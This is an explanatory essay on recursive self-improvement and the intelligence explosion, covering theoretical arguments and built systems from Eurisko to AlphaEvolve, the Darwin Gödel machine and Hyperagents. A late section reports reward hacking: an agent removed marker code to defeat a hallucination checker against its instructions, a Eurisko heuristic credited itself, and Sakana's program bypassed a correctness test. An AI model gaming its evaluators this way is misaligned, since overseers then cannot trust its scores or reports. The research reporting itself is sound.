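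He also considers the objection that each equal step might take exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answers that the selection pressure on our ancestors was roughly constant, yet each step towards humans did not take exponentially more time. But nobody has a scale for measuring those steps, and natural selection was improving brains rather than itself. He admits that all this is reasoning by analogy.

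### Hall's threshold

In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) asked whether there is some level of ability above which a program can improve itself without limit. Many AI researchers thought not, and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of programs meant to improve themselves, including Eurisko in the 1980s, had stopped making progress. But computing has a threshold of roughly this sort. Once a machine has a few basic abilities, it can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Hall calls the equivalent for learning "universality".

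Human-level AI might not be able to improve itself. People could build an AI as intelligent as a person, and it could build another just as intelligent, and so on without any gain. Running the AI faster would not necessarily help either. Hall estimates that an AI running at a thousand times human speed could take a college course in ten minutes, but if it were incapable of having some ideas, the extra speed would not change that.

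The limits of animal intelligence are one reason to doubt that universality exists. Chimpanzees learn a lot, but they will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they try. They can form only a limited range of concepts, and the same may be true of people, with a wider range.

Another reason for doubt is that every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some conclusions over others before the evidence settles the matter. A program that assumes every relationship is a straight line can learn one from two measurements, but it will never learn the shape of an orbit. If it also allowed curves, it could learn the orbit, but it would need more measurements. So faster learners tend to be narrower, and perhaps any learner fast enough to be useful is too narrow to improve without limit.

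On the other side, Hall points out that evolution faced the same difficulty, since each new structure multiplies the possible next ones. Evolution should therefore have stalled at single-celled life. Because it did not, some technique must keep narrowing the search as organisms become more complicated, and programmers might be able to copy it. Hall did not know what the technique was, but it might resemble the way mathematicians name a useful concept, such as a group, and then use it as a single unit in further work.

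He finds the example of the scientific community the most convincing argument. A scientist has a limited memory, eventually dies, and may spend a whole career defending a mistake. The community can drop the mistake and keep going, and there seems to be no upper bound on what it can learn. This also answers the argument from inductive bias. Each scientist has one set of assumptions, which is often wrong, but the community can search among many sets until it finds one that fits. If people can build a machine with the ability of a scientist, they can build a community of such machines.

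Hall concludes that universality is possible, but that the average person may be just below it. Unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He found this reassuring, because it meant any takeoff would be slower than people feared. In 2007 a single human-level AI would have needed one of the world's ten or so largest supercomputers, and he expected the first ones to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". His argument is much less reassuring now, because programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems learned to do well, and OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem at once.

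The scientific community is also weaker evidence than Hall suggests. Scientists have kept learning and have improved their methods, but their brains have stayed the same and are, in Yudkowsky's terms, a protected level. The history of science supports the claim that learning can continue without a known limit, but it is not an example of a learner redesigning itself.

### A machine that proves its own improvements

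In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could redesign every part of itself, with a guarantee that each change was worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 used mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other looks for proofs. The machine also has a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it may assume about its surroundings, and its utility function. This is a formula for what the machine is trying to achieve, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It works as follows:

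1. The proof searcher generates a possible rewrite, which may change any of the machine's software.
2. It looks for a proof that running the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.
3. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. If not, it tries other rewrites and other proofs.
4. The new software takes over. If the rewrite replaced the proof searcher, the new searcher looks for the next improvement.

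A hill-climber can get stuck because it takes any improvement it finds. The Gödel machine avoids this through the comparison in step 2. It switches to a rewrite only if it can prove that switching now beats continuing to search, including the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the utility function. The machine does not have to calculate exact utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile if it takes a second to install and doubles the speed of the proof searcher, and the machine has years left to run.

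The first proof could take a very long time to find. Schmidhuber's proposed searcher runs every possible proof-writing program and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. Suppose the programming language has 50 instructions and the shortest program that works is 20 instructions long. There are 50^20 programs of that length, about 10^34, so the working program gets about one in every 10^34 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, the machine would take roughly 300 million years to run each step of that program. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher is optimal, but only in how its running time grows as problems get harder, which leaves out constant factors like this one. The machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after the original had found a proof. Its designers could also give it a better searcher at the start. The later paper *New Millennium AI and the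 Convergence of History* says that practical Gödel machines did not yet exist and would probably need a careful choice of axioms and searcher.

Requiring a proof also rules out many real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine would have to ignore some helpful rewrites even with unlimited computing power. Schmidhuber replies that people cannot do much without a proof either, but people often adopt improvements they have tested and not proved. The Wrights chose their wings by measuring them, and AI researchers adopt a training method when it produces models that score better. To prove beforehand that the method will help, they would need axioms about human writing and the questions people will ask, and nobody knows how to write those axioms.

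Yampolskiy describes two further difficulties with proofs. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a machine may be unable to certify a successor that reasons the same way. In the "procrastination paradox", a change is just as desirable tomorrow as today, so the machine can put it off forever. Schmidhuber's paper includes a variant of the machine that might avoid this delay because it accepts any rewrite that provably does no harm.

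### No free lunch

A program could instead test a new search method on some problems and adopt it if it does better. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that such tests are worthless. David Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains the version for search, which he and William Macready published in 1997. A problem, in this theorem, assigns a score to every candidate in the search space. If we average over all possible problems, every search method does equally well after the same number of tests, as long as it never tests a candidate twice. In symbols, the sum

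Σ_f E(Φ | f, m, A)

is the same for every search method A. Here f runs through all the problems, m is the number of tests, and Φ is any measure of performance based on the scores the method has found.

Suppose three plots of land, A, B and C, lie in a row, and each has oil (1) or does not (0). Two prospectors both drill at A first. The sensible one assumes that neighbouring plots are alike, so she drills next at B if she finds oil and at C if she does not. The contrary one does the opposite. The table shows what each finds with the second well.

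| Oil at A, B, C | Sensible prospector | Contrary prospector |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Both strike oil with the second well in four of the eight cases. The result at A does not help them, because B and C each have oil in two of the four cases where A has oil.

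Wolpert applies the same reasoning to choosing between search methods. Suppose Professor Smith's methods have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far. If we treat every possible universe as equally likely, Smith's record is no reason to expect another win, even if Jones has been choosing candidates at random. On that assumption, we also have no reason to expect a program to do better on new problems by adopting whichever search method did best in its tests.

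### Searching for a better search

William Dembski and Robert Marks go further in *The Search for a Search* (2010), claiming that finding a good search is harder than doing the original search. Dembski is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes the view that life had an intelligent designer, and most of the dispute over this work has been about evolution. If the claim held for AI, a program would do better to work directly on its problems than to look for a better problem-solver.

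Their example is a grid of 16 squares, one of which is the target. A blind guess finds it with probability 1/16. They represent a search by 16 probabilities that add up to 1, one for each square where the search might end, and treat every such set of probabilities as equally likely. The chance that a randomly chosen search finds the target with probability at least q is then (1 − q)^15. This is about 1 in 75 for a search that succeeds at least a quarter of the time, and 1 in 32,768 for one that succeeds at least half the time. A blind guess is therefore far more likely to find the target than a random choice among searches is to pick one that will probably find it.

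In *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), the biologist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English replied to a later paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. They pointed out that most of the "searches" in this average ignore the candidates' scores, and some even prefer worse ones. They considered a piece of DNA 1,000 bases long. Each sequence has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it in one base, and a simple hill-climber moves to the best of them. After one move, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a random guess to have landed on the best sequence of all. They also simulated the climber on a landscape with no smooth slopes, where every sequence has a random fitness. It typically stopped at a sequence better than 99.98% of the others.

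Comparing candidates and keeping the better one is therefore enough to put a search far above the average that Dembski and Marks use. And researchers looking for a better AI system start with a search method that works, change it and compare the results, rather than drawing methods at random.

A good search method can also be worth a lot of effort if people use it many times. The Wrights' wind tunnel, for instance, helped them compare dozens of wing shapes and then design propellers. With a single target on a single grid, a good search method could be used only once.

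### Problems that share structure

The two arguments average over all possible problems or all possible searches, but real problems have a lot in common. Oil fields, for instance, usually extend under more than one plot. If the two cases where B differs from both its neighbours never occur, the sensible prospector strikes oil with the second well in four of the remaining six cases, and the contrary one in only two. Felsenstein and English make the same point about biology. Distant things usually affect each other only weakly, so small changes to an organism tend to have small effects, and the effects of two changes roughly add up. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (Panda's Thumb, 2015) quotes a defender of the theorems who conceded that physics would make the landscape somewhat smoother than chance would.

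One way to allow for structure is to assume that problems with short descriptions are more likely than problems with long ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that, under this assumption, some learning methods do better than others on average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about have this kind of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it.

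But a problem with a short description can still be hard to search. In a haystack problem, one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0. The problem can be described in a sentence, but the only way to find the candidate that scores 1 is to test them one by one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) finds that when simple problems are more likely, the advantage of a good search method over a bad one is quite small, because many simple problems are like this.

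Wolpert adds that even if some problems are more common than others, a search method still has to suit the common ones. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether, in AI design, good designs tend to lie near better ones and success on old problems predicts success on new ones. The theorems don't settle this, but decades of steady improvement in AI suggest that both have been true so far. Anyone who doubts that past success is any guide to the future would have to doubt the rest of science as well.

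### What a program can learn without outside input

Another theoretical limit is on how much information a program can gain by rewriting itself. The algorithmic information in an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a program with no outside input writes a successor, which writes another, and so on for a million generations. However long the last program is, the first program plus the instruction "run this for a million generations" describes it completely. The number one million takes only 20 binary digits and the rest of the instruction has a fixed length, so a million rounds of self-improvement add almost no algorithmic information. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the information gained grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of generations, and takes this to mean that such a program could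 gain very little knowledge.

This doesn't follow in an everyday sense of "knowledge". A million digits of pi contain little algorithmic information, because a short program can calculate them, but someone with the printed digits can look one up immediately. The axioms of mathematics and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis are also short, and a simple program could work through all possible proofs in order until it reached a proof of the hypothesis. The first proof it reached would contain very little information beyond what was in the program, even though mathematicians spent 167 years looking for one.

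AlphaGo Zero is an example from AI. It learned only from games against itself, so anyone with the same learning procedure and random numbers could, in principle, reproduce the trained player exactly. Training therefore added little algorithmic information, but it turned a beginner into a player that no human could beat. The gain was in speed, since the trained player finds in seconds good moves that would take an impossibly long calculation to work out from the rules alone.

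Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. He argues that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would imply that anyone who can learn Japanese already speaks it. The program could solve the problem eventually, but rewriting itself was still an improvement because it will need much less time for the next problem of the same kind.

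The information limit is more serious for facts about the world. No program can work out the side effects of a new drug from the rules of Go, however cleverly it rewrites itself, because it needs observations from outside. Today's AI systems start with a vast amount of human writing, so they have plenty of information to reorganise, and a computer can test whether a new training method works on a given set of data by running it. The limit therefore does little to stop software from getting better at training AI. It matters more for the step from there to superintelligence, which requires ability in medicine, politics and every other field.

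### Wang's simulation

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, by Wenyi Wang (2018), is one of the few attempts to work out how fast a self-improving search could be. (This is not the Wang who explained the proof about waves.) Wang imagines a finite set of programs, each of which can generate others from the set. The current program generates a candidate, and if the candidate has a better score, it takes over and generates the next one. Wang assumes that the programs have no memory, so each generates the others with fixed probabilities.

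The score is the expected number of steps to reach the best program. In Wang's small example, program 3 generates each of four programs with probability 1/4, so by itself it would take an average of four steps to produce program 1, the best. But it may first produce program 2, which generates program 1 with probability 3/4. If program 2 replaces program 3 as the generator whenever it appears, the average falls to 8/3 steps.

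Wang then ran simulations with up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The starting program chose at random from all of them, and each of the others chose from a random group of 10 to 100. Each time the number of programs doubled, the expected number of steps rose by roughly the same amount. Choosing at random from a million programs would take about a million tries on average, far more than the simulated search took.

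But someone has to calculate the scores beforehand, and Wang acknowledges that this takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The scores give each program's distance from the best one, so self-improvement is fast even when the programs are random. A real system would have to estimate how good a program is at producing better programs, perhaps by giving it design tasks, and Wang leaves open what happens when the estimates are noisy or biased. So the simulation shows how much good estimates would help, but not how to get them.

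### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 François Chollet, creator of the Keras software library for building neural networks, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky quoted and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published.

Chollet argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because every mind is specialised for its own problems. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky replied with an example about predicting a biased coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Another gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about 67%. The first rule is slightly better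 if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but the second can learn any bias. A person can also notice patterns that the second rule would miss, such as alternating heads and tails.

None of these predictors is best for every conceivable sequence, but some can learn many more of the patterns that actually occur. People are more general than octopuses in this sense. They have walked on the moon, though neither species evolved to do that. The reply seems right, and it is the same point about shared structure made earlier.

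Chollet also argued that if intelligence were so powerful, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and most do not. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people are weak evidence about minds with a different design, just as nobody could have concluded from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would never build rockets.

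Chollet's argument about civilisation is harder to dismiss. People rely on books, tools and the work of billions of others over thousands of years to invent things, and no individual could build a human-level AI from scratch. Chollet concluded that a single AI could not design one better than itself either. He argued that AI systems would contribute to civilisation as people do, and that progress would stay roughly linear because whenever one part of the process speeds up, another part holds it back.

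Yudkowsky replied that people had built up their knowledge of Go together, and AlphaGo Zero overtook them all in three days. He also cited an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together. He thinks that people combine their abilities badly, partly because speech is slow, and that AI systems need not have that problem.

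Both examples are games whose rules settle who has won. AlphaGo Zero could get everything it needed by playing itself, while scientists have to find out what the world is like. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some outside experience, but says Chollet never showed that getting it would slow the mind down much. That is fair, though Yudkowsky doesn't show that it wouldn't. Chollet's conclusion also assumes there is only one AI. If invention takes a civilisation, a company with enough computers could run a large population of AI researchers, which is close to what Hall thought necessary.

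They also disagree about the record of progress. Chollet said that science advances at a steady pace even though its discoveries aid further research. Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of the world economy, but broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, which he blamed on human bureaucracy. If the reason is instead that discoveries get harder to make, AIs doing research would face the same problem.

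Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. To test this, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast, since the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. If today's researchers instead got computers a thousand times faster, he guessed that progress would speed up by a factor of five at most. If the first guess is even roughly right, faster thinking could greatly speed up AI research without new hardware.

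## Self-improving programs that have been built

A program can try changes and judge them by their results, without the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. Computer scientist Douglas Lenat made the best-known early attempts, AM and Eurisko, in the 1970s and early 1980s. Critics of self-improving AI often cite them as failures. Hall finds this ironic because the programs came closer than others of their time to the kind of learning AI researchers wanted.

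### AM and Eurisko

AM, which Lenat finished in 1976, started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets and lists, and about 250 heuristics for developing them. Like Weber and Perkins's screwdriver, each concept was a frame with slots for such things as a definition, examples and a numerical rating of its interest. The heuristics filled empty slots and made new concepts by altering the definitions of old ones.

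Sometimes a very small change to a definition led AM to a new concept. AM had a definition of equality, a few lines long in the programming language Lisp, under which two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal. AM generalised this by dropping the condition about first items. The remaining definition is true of any two lists of the same length, and this led AM to the idea of number. It went on to multiplication, inverted it to get the divisors of a number, and applied a heuristic for looking at extreme cases, which led it to the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

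Mathematicians had known all of this for centuries. In 1984, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna also questioned how much of it AM had done by itself, because Lenat's description of the program did not always match its code.

AM's heuristics became less useful as the program moved from sets to numbers, and it could not make new ones. Lenat therefore built Eurisko, which stored heuristics in the same kind of frame as other concepts, so that one heuristic could alter another. For example, if a heuristic often applied but seldom led to anything worthwhile, another could make narrower versions of it.

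Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships within a budget. The program fought simulated battles overnight, and each morning Lenat threw out the results that looked useless. In 1981 he used Eurisko to win a national tournament with nearly a hundred slow, heavily armoured ships, and he won again with it the next year under changed rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit.

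Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) why the programs stopped finding much. Lisp is close to the language of mathematics, so a simple mathematical concept takes only a few lines, and a small change to those lines has a good chance of defining another concept. Deleting a condition from a two-line definition, for example, usually gives a more general concept. As AM built new concepts out of old ones, the definitions grew longer and small changes produced nonsense more often. Heuristics were even harder to change usefully, because some of them took pages of Lisp, and deleting a line from two pages of code usually gives a program that doesn't work.

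Eurisko got further because Lenat designed a new language for it, which divided each heuristic into many small slots, so that a small change to the code was again a small change in meaning. Much of the programs' apparent power had therefore come from the good match Lenat had arranged between language and subject. Eurisko could not design its own next language. Hall sees the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutating and recombining them. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

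### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A language model trained on a large amount of human code can propose sensible changes even to long programs, which removes much of Lenat's difficulty. DeepMind used one this way in FunSearch, which it described in *Nature* in January 2024.

One of FunSearch's problems is a larger version of the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features with three possible values, so there are 3⁴ = 81 cards. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all the same or all different. Twenty is the largest number of cards that can lie on the table without containing a set. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest collection anyone had found without a set had 496. FunSearch worked as follows:

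1. It stored programs that differed only in one function, which gave each card a priority. The rest of the program went through the cards in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a set.
2. It showed a language model a couple of the better functions and asked for an improved version.
3. A computer ran the new program and counted the cards it had collected.
4. FunSearch threw away programs that crashed or took too long and stored the others with their scores. It kept several separate populations, so that one early success could not take over, and from time to time it replaced the worst populations with copies of good programs from the others.

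This usually took about a million proposals. The best program found a collection of 512 cards.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a successor that can change whole programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. AlphaEvolve stores programs in a database and includes some of them in prompts to two of Google's Gemini models. The faster model proposes many changes, and the stronger one proposes fewer but better changes. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the changed programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct, highly ranked programs go back into the database, and the ranking also preserves variety, for example in program length.

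DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Another of its results is a small example of one search improving another. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, and the improved program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, from 1969, needed 49.

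AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one important routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Running the routine 23% faster saves about 19% of its time. If that amounts to 1% of the total, the routine took up only about 5% of training, so speeding it up further could never have saved more than that.

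So AlphaEvolve does feed back into the development of its own models, but the gain in this case was small. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. A shorter training run also produces the same model, which is no better at proposing the next change, although the company can use the time saved for other experiments. DeepMind reports further gains of the same kind, including a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Tuning a routine like the one in Gemini now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

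People still had to define success. DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in a few hours, but according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The loop seems fairly easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

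### The Darwin Gödel machine

AlphaEvolve changes other programs, while its own code stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that changes itself. It works on coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and some ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions. Each round goes like this:

1. The system keeps an archive of agents. The first is a simple one that can only run commands and view or overwrite files.
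2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and suggests one improvement. The parent then writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents attempt 200.
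5. The system keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that does worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets about 0.12. The weaker agent is therefore slightly more likely to have the next turn.

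The system ran for 80 rounds on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in real Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% in about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves a tool for replacing part of a file, and had learned to attempt a task several times and choose the best answer.

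Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed or missing. The Polyglot scores in the table come from the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive; latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

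The SWE-bench score rose by 30 points when the improved agents made the changes, compared with 19 when the starting agent made them all. So more than a third of the gain seems to have come from agents becoming better at improving agents, as premise 3 requires. But without the archive, self-improvement added only three points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. The researchers designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system could not alter either.

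In the Darwin Gödel machine, always building on the best agent worked hardly better than having the starting agent make every change. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar rule in the Self-Improving Coding Agent, in which the best version so far makes the next change. This is hill-climbing, and it could not have reached the Darwin Gödel machine's best SWE-bench agent by the same route, because two of that agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

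The Polyglot scores also show why a search needs fresh tests. When a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, that score is partly due to luck. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

### Do the gains transfer?

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent did only a little better on SWE-bench than the starting agent, scoring 24.5% against 20%. Both agents had learned something general, but how much depended on the benchmark they evolved on.

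Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model inside the agents. The improvements carried over well on SWE-bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the search, the starting agent scored 19% and the evolved agent 59.5%. The researchers concluded that the improvements generalise across models, but their Polyglot results support this much less. The system had evolved its Polyglot agents using OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the starting agent scored 32% and the evolved agent 33.3%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scores were 35.6% and 36.8%.

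On that benchmark, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent helped slightly more than 80 rounds of self-improvement with o3-mini. Some of those rounds may have compensated for weaknesses in o3-mini that the other models did not have. Zhang and colleagues note that better models have allowed people to use simpler agents on current coding benchmarks, though they expect tools, memory and separate checking to remain useful on harder work.

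### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel machine relies on the fact that getting better at coding, unlike getting better at writing poetry, also makes an agent better at changing its own code. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this reliance by letting the agent also change the procedure that proposes changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that an earlier program, Gödel Agent, also allowed this.

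In one test, the agents predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI research papers. In another, they wrote the reward formula for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on making the robot walk, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median score over five runs of 100 rounds each.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot reward |
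|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Improver stays as it began | 0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would have been right half the time. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant, but they needed no hand-adaptation, and the original Darwin Gödel machine scored 0 on both tests. On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as the Darwin Gödel machine had.

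The strongest evidence that an improver had improved comes from a new task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. The researchers took improvers that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The median result was 0.63, while the original improver scored 0 with the same number of rounds. Transferring the improver without the agent that had done the earlier tasks gave 0.62, and transferring only that agent gave 0.10.

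The improvements that had transferred were mostly good working habits. The improvers had written code to record scores over many rounds and to store notes for later versions. According to one note, the latest change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, so that it accepted 94% of papers and was right about only 52%. The next version added explicit grounds for rejection. A competent engineer would have kept such records from the start, so a system may be able to make these gains only once.

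The head start also faded. After 200 rounds of self-improvement, hyperagents with inherited improvers scored 0.64 at grading and those starting afresh scored 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The inherited methods helped the agents reach a good score sooner, but there was little sign that they raised the score the agents could eventually reach.

In these experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scores may be the cause, and say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The scores alone don't show whether later rounds were less productive, since going from 70% to 80% may be harder than going from 0 to 10%. But if the gains had been compounding strongly, improvement should not have stalled so soon.

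Other researchers have tried to improve the choice of parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel machine judges an agent by all its descendants. This makes sense because an agent that solves many tasks may still be bad at improving agents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, someone who knew the true value of this measure could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate this value, as with the scores in Wang's simulation. The Huxley-Gödel machine estimates it from the few descendants it has tested.

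### What people kept fixed

The table lists what each program could change and what its designers decided.

| System | What it could change | Base model | Evaluator | Search rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Concepts | None | Lenat's rules for what is interesting | Fixed heuristics |
| Eurisko | Concepts and heuristics | None | Simulated battles, scores for usefulness, Lenat's judgement | Heuristics could change; the code that ran them stayed fixed |
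| FunSearch | One function in a program | Fixed | The user's scoring program | Fixed |
| AlphaEvolve | Whole programs | Fixed during a search | The user's scoring program | Fixed |
| Darwin Gödel machine | The agent's tools and working methods | Fixed | Coding benchmarks | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its improver | Fixed | Benchmarks for each task | Fixed, except in one trial |

People also set the goal in every case, so the language-model systems still have what Yudkowsky calls a protected level. It includes the base model, which does nearly all of the reasoning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say that a future system could rewrite the script that trains its model, but they did not try this because training is expensive. AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by improving part of it, but did not change what the model learned.

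In the one trial where hyperagents could change the search rule, they began by choosing parents at random. In every run they soon came up with versions of a standard formula, known since 2002, for dividing effort between good candidates and neglected ones. They elaborated on this formula but did not find a better method than people had. Their average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' handwritten rule, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

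### Raising the score without doing the task

A search favors whatever its evaluator scores highly, even when the score is mistaken. Eurisko scored each heuristic for usefulness, based partly on the discoveries it had helped to make. One new heuristic's score quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat eventually worked out that this heuristic looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers.

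The Darwin Gödel machine did something similar in an experiment on false reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported made-up results for tests it had not used the tool to run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their code inserted markers whenever the agent used a tool, and a checker looked for the same markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would show that it was imitating a tool's output. After 150 rounds, one agent had reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after only two changes in its line of descent, because it had removed the code that inserted the markers and left the checker with nothing to find. Its instructions had said to leave the markers alone.

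The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they did not. Even with the code hidden, a search could evidently still by chance find a change that disabled the check.

A similar failure became public in February 2025. The Japanese company Sakana AI announced that an evolutionary program had made code for graphics chips up to a hundred times faster, but outside programmers soon found that some of the code did not do the required calculation. The company acknowledged that its program had bypassed the test for correctness.

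Longer searches make such failures more likely. If one proposed change in a hundred exploits a flaw in the evaluator, the chance of at least one such change is 55% in 80 rounds and 78% in 150. A real improvement may add a point or two to the score, while an exploit can raise it to the maximum, and the search then favours that agent as a parent. Its descendants may inherit the exploit, and the scores will no longer show which of them are better at the real task.

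Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the evaluator outside the hyperagents' control partly for this reason, and saved separate tasks for the final test. Researchers can use those tasks to detect high scores that don't carry over to new problems, but not flaws that the tasks share with the training tasks. A self-improving system that could also rewrite its evaluator might find better ways to measure progress, but it could also raise its score by making the test easier.

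## How fast search pays off as it expands

Even if invention is search and programs can do all of it, an intelligence explosion might not follow, because a search a thousand times larger may find something only slightly better. Hyperagents, for example, improved quickly at first and levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Economists have studied the same pattern in crop breeding and industrial research since the 1970s, using models that treat each experiment as a random draw from a distribution of possible ideas.

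### Sugarcane in Barbados

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) draws its model from the history of sugarcane breeding. Breeders at a station in Barbados crossed plants at random, grew the seedlings and kept the best. The station released ten important varieties this way from 1902 to 1912, but only one from 1914 to 1928.

In the model, each trial is one draw, and farmers use the best variety found so far. Suppose quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Most draws are then small, and each extra unit of quality makes a draw about 2.7 times rarer. The expected best of N draws is

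1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58

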